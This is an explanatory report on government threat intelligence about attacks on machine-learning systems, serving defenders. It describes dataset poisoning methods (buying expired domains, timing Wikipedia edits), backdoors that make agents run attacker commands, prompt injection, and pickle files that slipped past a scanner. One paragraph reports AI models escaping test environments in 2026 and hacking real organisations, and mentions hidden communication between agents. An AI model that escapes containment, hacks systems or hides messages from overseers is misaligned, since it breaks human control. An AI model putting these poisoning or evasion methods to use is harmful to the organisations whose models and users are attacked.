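# Government threat intelligence on attacks against machine-learning systems

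## What government threat intelligence is and how machine-learning systems are attacked

Government threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods that a state's cybersecurity agencies collect, analyse and pass to the people who defend computer systems. Some of it is secret, but much is public, including notices about current hacking campaigns, lists of software flaws that attackers exploit, and yearly assessments of what criminals and foreign services will probably do next. Since about 2023, a growing share of this intelligence has concerned machine learning, the branch of computing in which a program, called a model, gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, face-recognition checks and chatbots depend on such models. An attacker can corrupt the data, fool the finished model, copy it, or plant instructions in the text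 it processes. Several of these attacks are very different from a conventional break-in.

*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), published by NIST, the US standards institute, defines threat information as anything that might help an organisation protect itself or detect an attacker. This information becomes intelligence once someone has combined, interpreted or enriched it enough to support a decision. For example, an internet address becomes intelligence when someone adds a note that a known gang used it last week to control compromised machines in hospitals. Some uses are operational, such as loading that address into a firewall straight away, while others are strategic, such as redesigning a network because of what attackers have been doing for a year.

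### The agencies

The agencies differ in what they are able to see, which goes some way to explain what they publish.

- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, belongs to the US Department of Homeland Security. It helps protect civilian federal networks, advises the private operators of critical infrastructure, and publishes alerts and vulnerability lists.
- NSA, the US National Security Agency, collects foreign signals intelligence and secures military and intelligence systems. It set up an AI Security Center in 2023 to write guidance with industry. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, NSA will also test new AI models against a secret benchmark that it is to develop with CISA and the Treasury.
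- The FBI investigates computer crime in the US, so many of its warnings grow out of cases and victims' complaints.
- NCSC-UK, the British National Cyber Security Centre, is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.
- ASD's ACSC, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, sits inside the Australian Signals Directorate.
- Canada's Cyber Centre is likewise a branch of that country's signals intelligence agency.
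- CERT-FR is the incident-response team of ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency.
- ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, mostly compiles and advises. Since 2025 it has also run a European vulnerability database.
- CNCERT coordinates the response to computer incidents in China and issues public warnings there.

The US, British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand agencies make up the Five Eyes partnership and often sign a single document. When advice from such a document appears on five government sites, it counts as one judgement rather than five independent confirmations.

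### What they publish

| Product | Decision it supports | How soon it goes stale |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance sheet | How to build, buy or configure a system | Years, unless the technology changes sooner |
| Alert or advisory | What to block, look for or patch this week | Days or weeks for addresses, months or more for methods |
| Vulnerability catalogue | Which flaws to fix first | An entry matters until the last affected copy has its patch |
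| Threat assessment | Where to spend next year's money | A year or two |
| Sharing process | Whom to tell after an attack, and whom to hear from | The contacts last; the reports age like alerts |

The periods in the last column are rules of thumb based on how easily an attacker can make a change. An attacker can rent a new server in minutes but needs much longer to learn a new way of working. A guidance sheet recommends practices and doesn't report a particular attack, so less of it can go out of date, but it still ages. For example, the 2016 NIST guide reproduces version 1.0 of the Traffic Light Protocol, a labelling scheme that has since moved to version 2.0.

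A sharing process is a standing arrangement rather than a document. Members of one industry, for example, report attacks to each other through an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. Johnson and colleagues quote Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security on the aim, which is for "one organization's detection to become another's prevention". They also describe several obstacles. Outside information is useful only to an organisation equipped to act on it, and someone must first confirm that it is correct and that the threat is relevant. Some government information is also classified. Clearances take time and money to obtain, and in the US foreign employees cannot hold them.

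### Indicators, identifiers and exchange formats

An indicator of compromise, a trace that suggests an attack, is the most concrete information an agency can share. It may be the address of a server that controls infected machines, a suspicious domain, the subject line of a malicious email or a file hash. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. Anyone who has it can check other files for exact copies, but changing one byte of a file produces a different hash. A technique describes how attackers reach a goal, in enough detail that a defender can recognise it in another incident even if every address and file is new. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI.

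A CVE identifier, written as CVE, a year and a number, refers to one software vulnerability in one product, so that an agency, a vendor and a customer can be sure they mean the same flaw. CISA's KEV catalogue lists the vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited; a CVE identifier alone is not evidence of exploitation. CVE works well for bugs in the software around a model but less well for the model itself, whose weakness may be a tendency it learned from data rather than a faulty line of code. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found no widely accepted standard for classifying such weaknesses and judged the existing attempts incomplete or inconsistent.

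Machines need a common format to exchange this information, and STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) provides one. It has record types for indicators, malware, techniques, vulnerabilities and attackers, and another that links them, so a program can trace a file hash to a piece of malware and then to the group that uses it. An indicator record contains a pattern to match and the date from which it is valid, and the producer can add an expiry date. TAXII, the companion protocol, transfers the records over ordinary encrypted web connections. An agency or company keeps a collection on a server, and its partners' security tools fetch new records from it.

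STIX 2.1 has standard objects for files, addresses and processes, but none for models, datasets or prompts. Analysts can describe a malicious model file with the file object, but they have to put a poisoned training record or an injected instruction in free text, or in a custom extension that the receiving tool may not support.

The Traffic Light Protocol, maintained by FIRST, the international association of incident-response teams, sets out who may see a report. Under version 2.0, TLP:RED restricts a report to the individuals who receive it. TLP:AMBER lets them share it on a need-to-know basis within their organisation and with its clients, while TLP:AMBER+STRICT limits sharing to the organisation. TLP:GREEN allows circulation within a community but not publication, and TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. Reports that could identify a victim often circulate at AMBER and never appear on an agency's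 website, so the website alone is a poor basis for judging the agency.

### The main attacks on machine learning

NIST also supplies the vocabulary for the attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers, and generative AI, which produces text or images. It classifies each attack by the stage at which it happens and by the attacker's goal, control and knowledge. The goal may be to make a system unusable (availability), make it produce wrong results (integrity) or obtain protected information (privacy). Generative systems have a fourth category, misuse, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on a model's output. An attacker may control training data, the model's internal settings or the documents that a chatbot will read, or may only be able to send queries like any customer. Each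 class of attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. These are worth checking against the report's official page before copying, because NIST reported an error there in June 2025 affecting the page where the index begins.

Poisoning happens during training. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to mislead its spam filter, so that later malicious messages would get through. They needed no access to Google's computers, because the filter kept learning from incoming mail. An attack this large leaves a surge in the records of incoming data, and if it degrades the whole model, routine accuracy measurements will usually show the damage. A backdoor is much harder to detect. In the first published version, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, which made the trained classifier assign any image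 with the patch to the class they had chosen. A backdoored model can behave normally on all other inputs, so an accuracy test may not reveal the attack. The best evidence is in the training data, if the operator kept a copy.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input rather than the model. A commercial phishing-page detector sent human analysts 4,600 samples that it could not classify with confidence, and researchers who reviewed them found 100 that attackers had doctored. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the mathematical methods, common in the research literature, for finding the smallest change that will fool a model. The evidence was the altered images in the review queue, which a firewall would not monitor. An attacker who tunes an input against a live service must query it repeatedly, typically fewer than 1,000 times with recent methods,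 and these near-identical requests may stand out in a log.

Attackers also use queries for model extraction, trying to copy a model, or learn how it is built, from its answers. Researchers have recovered the internal width and one layer of commercial language models this way, through the same interface that customers use. Vassilev and colleagues write that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, because knowing a model's internals helps an attacker prepare stronger ones. The operator's evidence is again the query log. Limiting queries and flagging suspicious ones helps, though a well-resourced attacker can get around both measures.

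Other privacy attacks expose information about people in the training data. Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. If the set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, membership alone reveals that a person has the disease. The simplest method relies on training reducing a model's error, or loss, on the examples it has seen. The attacker computes the loss L(x) for record x and concludes that x was in the set if L(x) < t, where the threshold t is the average loss on training examples. One ordinary-looking query per record can be enough, so the attack may leave no recognisable trace. Extraction of training text is easier to spot, because the model's output will match a known document. Researchers extracted fragments of *New York Times* articles from language models by supplying one sentence and letting the model continue.

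Prompt injection works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. In the direct form, the user types the hostile text. In the indirect form, a third party hides it in a web page or document that the model later processes, and the victim is often the user. Researchers have shown that planted text telling a chatbot it may not use its search tool can disable the tool without any change to the software. An attack leaves evidence in the injected text and in the log of what the model did next. In some tests, a small set of fixed queries, such as a request to repeat the whole conversation, recovered more than 60% of hidden instructions. A defender can search for those phrases, but the search will miss attackers who word the same request differently.

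Supply-chain compromise reaches victims through software libraries, datasets or ready-made models that they chose to install. Its traces are the most familiar to security teams. Krawczyk and colleagues reprint findings from investigations by the security company ReversingLabs: the hashes of four malicious files from two repositories on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and a related internet address. Defenders can search for these with existing tools. Because exact hashes miss edited copies, Krawczyk and colleagues also propose similarity digests, an idea from malware research that gives related files related fingerprints. Neither method would expose a backdoor in a model that nobody has reported, and such backdoors can survive when the buyer trains the model further.

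Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leave ordinary break-ins at the servers that host models to traditional cybersecurity. That scope is too narrow for threat intelligence, because an intruder who steals a model through an unpatched web interface has still attacked an AI system, and agencies have CVE numbers and indicators ready for this kind of case. Statistical attacks are harder to write advisories about. No proof of security exists for the widely used learning algorithms, and most defences are used because they seem to work, so an agency can seldom tell readers to install a patch.

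### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

The term "AI threat" covers both attacks on AI and attacks that use AI. An attack on AI targets a model, its data or the software that runs it, as the emails that flooded Gmail's filter did. An attack that uses AI may have any target. For example, a criminal might have a language model write convincing phishing messages to a company's accountants. Even excellent advice on attacks that use AI may contain nothing for an engineer who has to protect a model. Specialists also conflate the two. Krawczyk and colleagues set out to study threat intelligence for AI systems, but their chapter on threats begins with automated malware, phishing and deepfakes.

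Some attacks both target AI and use it. In the second half of 2020 ID.me, a service that verified faces for several US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, many of them meant to obtain unemployment benefits fraudulently. Some people used deepfakes, and so attacked one AI system with another. Others held up pictures or wore masks, which required no AI. Prosecutors later accused a New Jersey man of a $2.5 million fraud in which he used wigs to pass the checks.

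In a newer kind of incident, which fits neither description, the model itself is the intruder and no outsider has attacked it. Over the summer of 2026, models from several companies escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. In October, CISA, NSA and a Commerce Department centre issued voluntary guidance on test environments for advanced models. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies want developers to search their own systems for hidden communication between AI agents, which are models that act through tools with little supervision.

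That guidance refers to "SI systems". On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government use with "super intelligence", or SI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*. It covers every executive department and agency, but some still wrote "AI" in early December (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). A search of US advisories from late 2026 therefore has to include both terms. In those advisories, "SI" usually means what other countries' agencies call AI.

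### Three questions for any product

Readers can judge how much a government product offers someone defending a machine-learning system by asking three questions. Does it concern attacks on AI? Does it report something observed, such as an incident, a campaign or an exploited flaw, rather than only what could happen? Does it give defenders something to search for, such as a hash, an address, a version number or at least a pattern of behaviour that would show in a log? If the answer to the second or third question is no, the document can still help a team designing a system, which needs sound practice more than indicators, but a team investigating a suspected attack will have to look elsewhere. The list of malicious files from Hugging Face meets all three criteria, but it came from a company's investigators, not a government.

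## Poisoned training data and the 2025 AI Data Security sheet

On 22 May 2025, NSA's AI Security Center, CISA, the FBI and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*, a joint guidance sheet on protecting the data that AI systems learn from and process. Canada, the remaining Five Eyes member, did not co-author it. According to CISA's release notice, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, the guidance is for defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Most of these organisations use AI systems but do not train large models themselves.

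The agencies sort the risks into three areas. The data supply chain covers data collected by outsiders, which may be bad when it arrives, and data that an intruder alters later. Maliciously modified data covers deliberate poisoning, but also missing metadata, statistical bias and accidental duplicates. Data drift is a change over time in the data a working system receives, for example when a supplier switches from miles to kilometres, and it can happen without an attacker. A good part of the sheet is therefore about data quality.

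Its ten general steps are:

1. Use reliable sources and record where data came from, in a signed log that allows additions but no deletions.
2. Check with hashes that nobody has altered data in storage or transit.
3. Sign the original data and every revision digitally.
4. Process data on trusted infrastructure.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and restrict access to it.
6. Encrypt it.
7. Keep it on certified storage devices.
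8. Use privacy techniques such as masking personal details.
9. Erase drives securely before reuse.
10. Repeat the risk assessment regularly.

Only the sheet's first three steps deal directly with the integrity of training data. Steps 4 and 5 make it harder for an intruder to change data that an organisation already holds. Most of the others keep data secret, which does not help when an attacker has poisoned a public web page.

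CISA lists the sheet under an advisory number, AA25-142A, for the 142nd day of 2025, with a two-paragraph summary titled *AI Data Security*. Neither the summary nor the sheet contains an indicator, a named attacker or an incident, so counting US advisories on attacks against AI by advisory number gives a total that is one too high. The sheet's figures on poisoning come from a single research paper, by a team mostly from Google, on two ways of getting bad data into a training set.

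### Split-view poisoning

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) starts with how curators distribute large image datasets. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage them from sharing the images, so they publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each. LAION-5B, one of the largest, has five billion entries. Anyone training a model downloads the images from the original sites, perhaps years later.

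The attack exploits domain names that go back on sale when site owners stop paying for them. The attacker searches the published list for expired domains and buys those that hold the most listed images per dollar. The attacker then puts new pictures at the old addresses, choosing them to suit the list's unchanged captions. From then on, everyone who downloads the dataset receives the attacker's pictures, while the curator's records describe the old ones. The attack's name refers to these two views of one dataset.

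At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images listed in LAION-400M (about 408 million) or COYO-700M (about 747 million) for no more than $60 a year. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of COYO-700M. Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on its release day 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for a total of $1,000 or less.

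Carlini and colleagues tested whether people still downloaded old datasets, since poisoning them would achieve little if nobody did. They bought six domains from each dataset, served no images and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images under their control, and if at least half of its requests to their domains were for that dataset. They still counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also tested the effect of poisoning on a private copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made the trained model mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. Another 1,000-image attack made a safety filter label a chosen picture unsafe more than 90% of the time.

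### Frontrunning

The second attack needs only a few minutes' control of a page. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and editors of the English site undo about half of all bad edits within five minutes, so vandalism at a random moment rarely reaches a training set. But developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia produces twice a month. A snapshot preserves whatever a page contained when the software copied it, even if an editor corrects the page right afterwards.

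An attacker therefore wants to know when the software will copy a given article. It went through articles in the order of their identification numbers, at nearly the same speed each time, and Wikipedia published the start time. If s is the start of the current snapshot, s′ the start of the previous one and t′ the moment at which the article's turn came last time, the next copy will happen at about

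t ≈ s + (t′ − s′).

Wikipedia does not publish the time at which it copied an article for its last snapshot, but the public edit history narrows it down, because the snapshot includes some edits and omits slightly later ones. Most predictions of the next copy time were right to within about 30 minutes. The attacker edits the article shortly before that time, early enough for the copy to include the edit and late enough that no editor reverts it first.

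Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have used this method to poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They counted an edit as successful only if it was made before the earliest time the article might be copied and would have lasted until the latest, judging by how quickly editors usually revert changes. Across 35 other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest figure was 25.3%. These figures are higher partly because smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when each article will be copied.

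NSA and its partners overstate the evidence when they write that industry analysis "demonstrated" that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues estimated that figure without making any edits, for ethical reasons, and expected limits on editing speed and bans on IP addresses to keep a real attacker below it. However, they assumed one attempt per article, and an attacker interested in only a few articles could try repeatedly.

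### How the recommended checks perform

The agencies recommend that curators counter split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of every image, and that downloaders discard any file that does not match. This stops the attack completely if the curator computed the hash before the domain changed hands. The check also discards much harmless data, because websites resize and recompress their pictures. Of 3.3 million images that Google collected for one dataset in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched. Looser hashes that tolerate small changes would save many of the rest, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that still matches.

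After the researchers' warning, the maintainers of six datasets added hashes, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version still had no hashes. Two older datasets had included hashes for years, but almost none of the download scripts people wrote for them checked the hashes.

A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash. If the attacker already owned the domain when the curator's software visited, the hash will match the poisoned image. Hashes cannot detect frontrunning, because the malicious edit is in the official snapshot and every faithful copy will match it. Digital signatures have the same limitation, because they identify who vouched for the data, and that person may have been deceived.

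The agencies instead recommend changing the timing of snapshots. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, and editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch a bad edit, about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24) would be safe from a badly timed attack. Holding the snapshot back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections would catch about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% if it were held for five minutes. Both defences are weaker if attackers keep restoring their edits from new accounts or make changes too subtle for a human reader to notice.

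Only Wikipedia can take those measures. The agencies advise organisations that download its snapshots to check for manipulation and use only copies that a trusted party has verified, but they do not give a method for checking. One possible method uses Wikipedia's public edit history. A downloader could wait a few days, look up which edits editors reversed soon after the snapshot, and remove the affected passages.

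General web crawls are harder to defend because they have neither an original version to compare with nor an editor in charge. The agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by trusting a caption only if it appears with the same image on many websites. They advise organisations that cannot do the necessary checks to avoid web-crawled data for now.

More recent work casts doubt on the consensus approach. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who uses bots to post comments under ordinary web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a sample of about 180,000. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove low-quality pages. The chance that an attempt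 on a random page ends in a training set is then

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the data. That is a lot to do by hand but feasible with software, although the estimate leaves out spam protection that researchers cannot see in a saved page. An attacker working at this scale puts the same claim on thousands of unrelated sites, and a simple consensus rule would count that as agreement. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text or removing them, which would be a more direct defence.

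### The 250-document experiment

The agencies' advice, like most earlier research, measured poison as a share of the training data. In October 2025, five months after the sheet, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment that undermined this measure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

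Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They measured the effect with perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for nonsense, and counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, with the rise exceeding 200 by the end of training.

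The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with the number an attacker would have needed to poison 0.1% of the training data, a share earlier researchers often assumed.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
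| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

The experiment found that poisoning a model took a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, not a fixed share of the training data, so bigger models were not necessarily harder to poison. Souly and colleagues think this may be because larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the poisoned examples being diluted in a larger training set. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to whether the model learned the backdoor.

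Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, however, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic also pointed out that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into the training data. The number of documents matters less, because an attacker who can guarantee that one page is included can make it longer.

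Two papers from 2026 reported different results after that later training. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one brand over a rival, making up 0.1% of the training tokens. This raised their largest (1.3-billion-parameter) model's preference for that brand by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after assistant training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also poisoned 0.1% of the data, but to teach a more dangerous behaviour, in which an AI agent runs a command of the attacker's choosing when it meets the trigger. Their backdoor survived. With a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests, their 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command in about half of all attempts, even though all its later training was clean.

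For this behaviour, the attack failed completely in all five runs that used 250 documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents and a different trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. The 250 figure therefore applies to one simple behaviour, and nobody has established a safe number for the others. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, attacks at a 0.1% poisoning rate succeeded more often on larger models, but their largest model was far smaller than commercial ones.

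### Advice framed in proportions

The 2025 experiment most clearly undercuts the agencies' suggestion to add more clean data. They recommend creating slightly altered copies of existing examples to "outnumber" the poisoned samples so that the model "forgets" them, provided the poisoned examples are few. The experiment used only 250 poisoned examples, but vast amounts of clean text did not remove their effect. Further clean training after the last poisoned example did slowly weaken a related backdoor, so the order of the data may matter more than the ratio.

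Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can make the attack more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the same model had written while instructed to answer in German. Every request in this set came from a user called Michael. The trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists requested by other users or by no named user, the trained model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned set, so the model learns to connect the behaviour with the name only when clean examples show the task without the name.

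This happened only when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data and lacked the trigger; unrelated text weakened the effect. But slightly altered copies of existing clean examples are likely to resemble the poisoned data that closely. The experiments used small models and much higher shares of poison than an attacker could achieve in a web crawl, so they do not show that more data is generally harmful. They show that training a model on a purchased dataset alone is an inadequate test, because a dataset that passes may still create a backdoor when the buyer mixes it with other data.

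Spot checks have a similar weakness. If 250 documents in a collection of 100 million are poisoned and reviewers read 10,000 at random, the chance that they see any poisoned document is 1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^10,000, or about 2.5%. A supplier could truthfully report that more than 99.999% of the documents were clean. The sheet's first three steps have held up better than its advice on dilution because they control where data comes from, which does not depend on the proportion of poisoned documents.

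The agencies' rule for telling an attack from drift is also outdated. They advise operators that slow changes in accuracy are probably drift, while abrupt ones probably mean someone is trying to compromise the model. This may catch an attacker who wants to ruin a model's performance, but a backdoor causes neither kind of change until someone uses the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

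### What an advisory on a real campaign would contain

A useful advisory on split-view poisoning would list the domains the attacker bought, the purchase dates, the affected datasets and the hashes of the planted images. Carlini and colleagues have shown how an investigator could compile such a list. They searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different images. In one dataset, the only match was a domain dealer who answered every request with an advertisement. A search of a few thousand domains in LAION-400M also found nothing malicious. The agencies cite their paper but leave out the search method, which is the closest thing to an indicator in the paper.

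After a frontrunning campaign, defenders would need the snapshot dates, the affected articles, the revision numbers and the accounts responsible. After a backdoor attack, they would most need the trigger phrase, so they could search their training data for it and test their models. Publishing the phrase would also show others how to activate the backdoor in models already in use, so an agency might well send it to developers under TLP:AMBER instead.

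The 2025 sheet gives none of these details. Its 34 references include standards, guidance and research papers, but no incident reports or earlier advisories on a poisoning campaign. The British government's part in the later experiment was also published as research, in Souly and colleagues' paper and the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*. If an agency does issue a list of poisoned domains or revisions, developers will need a record of their training data to check it against, such as the source log from the sheet's first step, because they can't look up the entries in a finished model.

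## Malicious model files and the eight-agency supply chain guidance

Most organisations that use machine learning start with a finished model that someone else trained, so they have no training data to inspect. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) set out what they can check instead in an October 2025 guidance sheet, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. In March 2026 ASD reissued it with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the US. NSA signed for the US, without CISA or the FBI. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations*, organisations that develop or deploy AI systems should use the guidance to decide what to ask vendors. Each risk comes with a key question, such as how the organisation verifies that nobody has compromised a saved model.

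### What the March 2026 revision added

The change log, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists four new sections:

- Supply chain integrity assessments cover the sensitivity of the data, who owns or controls a component, and the technical threats.
- Revised risk management includes threat modelling and an incident response plan for the AI supply chain.
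- Quarantine and testing means keeping outside data on isolated systems while automated tools scan it for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks. The data moves to internal systems only if it passes.
- Performance testing means checking a model's behaviour at the start and at intervals afterwards, against reference data that nobody has tampered with.

Performance testing is only partly new, because the October version already recommended initial and periodic tests. The quarantine applies to data, while for models the agencies advise testing each version before approving it but do not say where to run the tests. Testing requires loading the model, and a malicious file can run code as soon as someone loads it, so a careful team would use an isolated machine for models too.

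ASD removed some figures in the revision without noting this in the change log. In October 2025, it cited surveys in which about 65% of organisations had suffered an AI-related data leak, 13% had reported breaches of their AI systems and about 25% had been victims of data poisoning. The revision replaces the first figure with "the majority" and the other two with "several organisations". In both versions, ASD also says joint reporting has confirmed that attackers are already poisoning training data. This reporting appears to be the May 2025 sheet, which describes no such attack.

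### The five components

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, NCSC-NZ's copy of the revised text, divides the supply chain into five components. The numbers in the table are the endings of the NISTAML identifiers the agencies assign to each risk.

| Component | Risks | NIST identifiers | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Poor or biased data | None, as it is not an attack | Document how the data was collected |
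| | Poisoning | .012, .013, .021, .023, .024 | Quarantine, trusted sources, hashes |
| | Exposure of training data | .031 to .034, .037, .038 | Remove or disguise sensitive details |
| Models | Code in saved files | Part of .05 | Use file formats that cannot run code |
| | Poisoned models | .011, .026, .051 | Test models and keep a register of approved versions |
| | Malware hidden in a model | Part of .05 | Scan, prune or compress the model |
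| | Evasion | .022, .025 | Train on hostile inputs |
| Software | Vulnerable or fake libraries | None | Scan, patch and list all software components |
| Infrastructure and hardware | Flaws in drivers and firmware for AI chips | None | Require signed firmware and verified start-up |
| Third-party services | A supplier's weak security, unclear responsibilities | None | Write audit rights and data limits into contracts |

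The last three components have no identifiers because NIST's taxonomy doesn't cover conventional break-ins, which fall under ordinary cybersecurity. The agencies map the whole guidance to a single technique in MITRE ATLAS, AI Supply Chain Compromise, whereas the October version only listed ATLAS under further reading. Readers can use the NIST identifiers to look up how each attack on data or models works, but the ATLAS mapping is too broad to help an analyst classify an incident.

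The revision also tells organisations to require an AI bill of materials, a list of what went into a system. For a model, the list should include the sources of its training data and its known limitations. If the supplier filled it in truthfully, a buyer could use the list to identify which of its systems contain a model later found to be malicious.

### How a model file can run code

To save a trained model, a program converts the structures in its memory into a file, a step called serialisation. Python's pickle module is a popular tool for this. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and Python carries them out as it reads them. Some instructions name a function and call it. Legitimate files use these calls to rebuild the tables of weights, the numbers a model has learned, but an attacker can use them to run a command on the victim's computer. The command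 runs while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model, and has the permissions of whoever opened the file.

A backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers, so loading it does not harm the computer, and inspecting it does not reveal an attacker's command as taking apart a malicious pickle file can. Formats such as safetensors, which store arrays of numbers and a description of their layout, prevent commands from running when a file is loaded but preserve a backdoor exactly. The agencies recommend such formats and say they rarely have significant downsides.

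*Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Safetensors and GGUF, another format that stores numbers with a structured header, took up more than 90% of Hugging Face's model storage in 2025. That share is by size, so it does not show how often people still load pickle files. Avoiding pickle does not remove every risk. JFrog's *Machine Learning Model Threat Categories* includes TensorFlow and Keras models that contain malicious operations, and archives that try to write files outside their own folder.

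The agencies also warn about malware hidden in a model's weights or metadata, which antivirus software may not scan. The malware is stored in pieces that code has to reassemble before they can do harm. Fine-tuning the model, pruning it (removing some weights) or compressing it can break the hidden program, but often makes the model perform somewhat worse. The agencies suggest the same treatment for poisoned models, where it is less dependable. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which specially built backdoors survived fine-tuning, and one in which backdoors passed to a second model trained to imitate the first.

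### Who published the searchable detail

On 20 January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models to Hugging Face. Each opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's server through which the attacker can issue commands. Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had not flagged either model. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, normally stores a model as pickle data in a ZIP archive. These two models were compressed with 7z instead, which is probably why the scanner missed them.

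ReversingLabs found a second weakness in the scanner. In both models, the pickle data caused an error shortly after the malicious instructions. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before searching it for dangerous functions, while Python starts executing the file without checking it first. To test this, the researchers made a harmless pickle that wrote a line of text to disk, then inserted one faulty byte near the end. Picklescan reported an error but did not flag the dangerous function. Loading the file also caused an error, but only after the text had been written to disk.

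Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and changed the scanner. Judging by screenshots of the repositories, the models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*. They may not have harmed anyone. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like a trial of the method. The company published these indicators:

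| Indicator | Where to search | How an attacker avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Four SHA-1 file hashes | Stored models and backups | Change any byte |
| The repositories glockr1/ballr7 and who-r-u0000, followed by a row of zeros | Download logs and scripts that fetch models | Open another account |
| The address 107.173.7.141 | Firewall and network logs | Rent another server |

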